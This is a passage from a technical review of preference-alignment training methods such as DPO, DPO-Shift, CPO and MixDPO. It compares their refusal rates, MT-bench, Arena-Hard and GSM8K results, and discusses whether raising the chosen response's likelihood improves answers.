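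Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. The refusal rate on held-out requests was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after their method. The difference between DPO and their method is about three requests out of roughly 65. Combining their method with a CHES filter, which drops the pairs most likely to cause displacement, raised the refusal rate to 87.7%, compared with 78.5% for the filter alone. DPO did far less damage here than in the original experiment, so this was an easier test.

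*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) departs further from the usual gradient step. It tries small parameter changes and favours those that raise the preferred response's likelihood and lower the rejected response's, so it checks both likelihoods directly. The method is meant for pairs of similar responses, which can carry useful information even when a margin-based loss handles them badly.

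### Whether a likelier chosen response means better answers

Most of these repairs assume that the chosen response should gain probability. DPO-Shift can test this assumption directly, because lowering f steadily raises the chosen response's probability. The table shows MT-bench scores after training on *UltraFeedback*.

| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
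| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.65 | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Mild shifts sometimes helped Llama, but no fixed value of f improved on DPO for Qwen. The strongest shifts gave chosen responses the highest probabilities but produced some of the worst scores. At f = 0.95, perplexity on the chosen responses (a measure of how poorly the model predicts them) was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO, yet neither model scored higher on MT-bench. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in a separate comparison when f was close to 1, but the judge saw the chosen response and rewarded answers for resembling it.

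*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking models during training. Making chosen responses as likely as possible, and the others as unlikely as possible, did not give the best performance. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two reduced the win rate after 1,000 steps. A likelihood term could control the probability of chosen responses, but raising that probability too far also hurt performance.

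The type of task matters too. Mao and colleagues compared several losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Arena-Hard for open-ended requests and GSM8K for mathematics.

| Loss | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.1% | 78.5% |
| DPO | 62.2% | 70.5% |
| SimPO | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| CPO | 44.9% | 79.2% |
| BNF | 52.1% | 77.0% |

CPO, which includes a likelihood term for the chosen response, preserved the model's mathematical ability but improved open-ended answers the least. DPO improved them the most but lowered the mathematics score by 8 points. BNF fell between the two, although with Mistral 7B it lowered the mathematics score more than DPO did.

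Changing which pairs the model trains on, and in what order, may work at least as well as changing the loss. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), MixDPO orders the training pairs by difficulty and keeps the hard pairs that other methods discard. With Llama 3 8B on *UltraFeedback*, it had higher win rates than both DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term.
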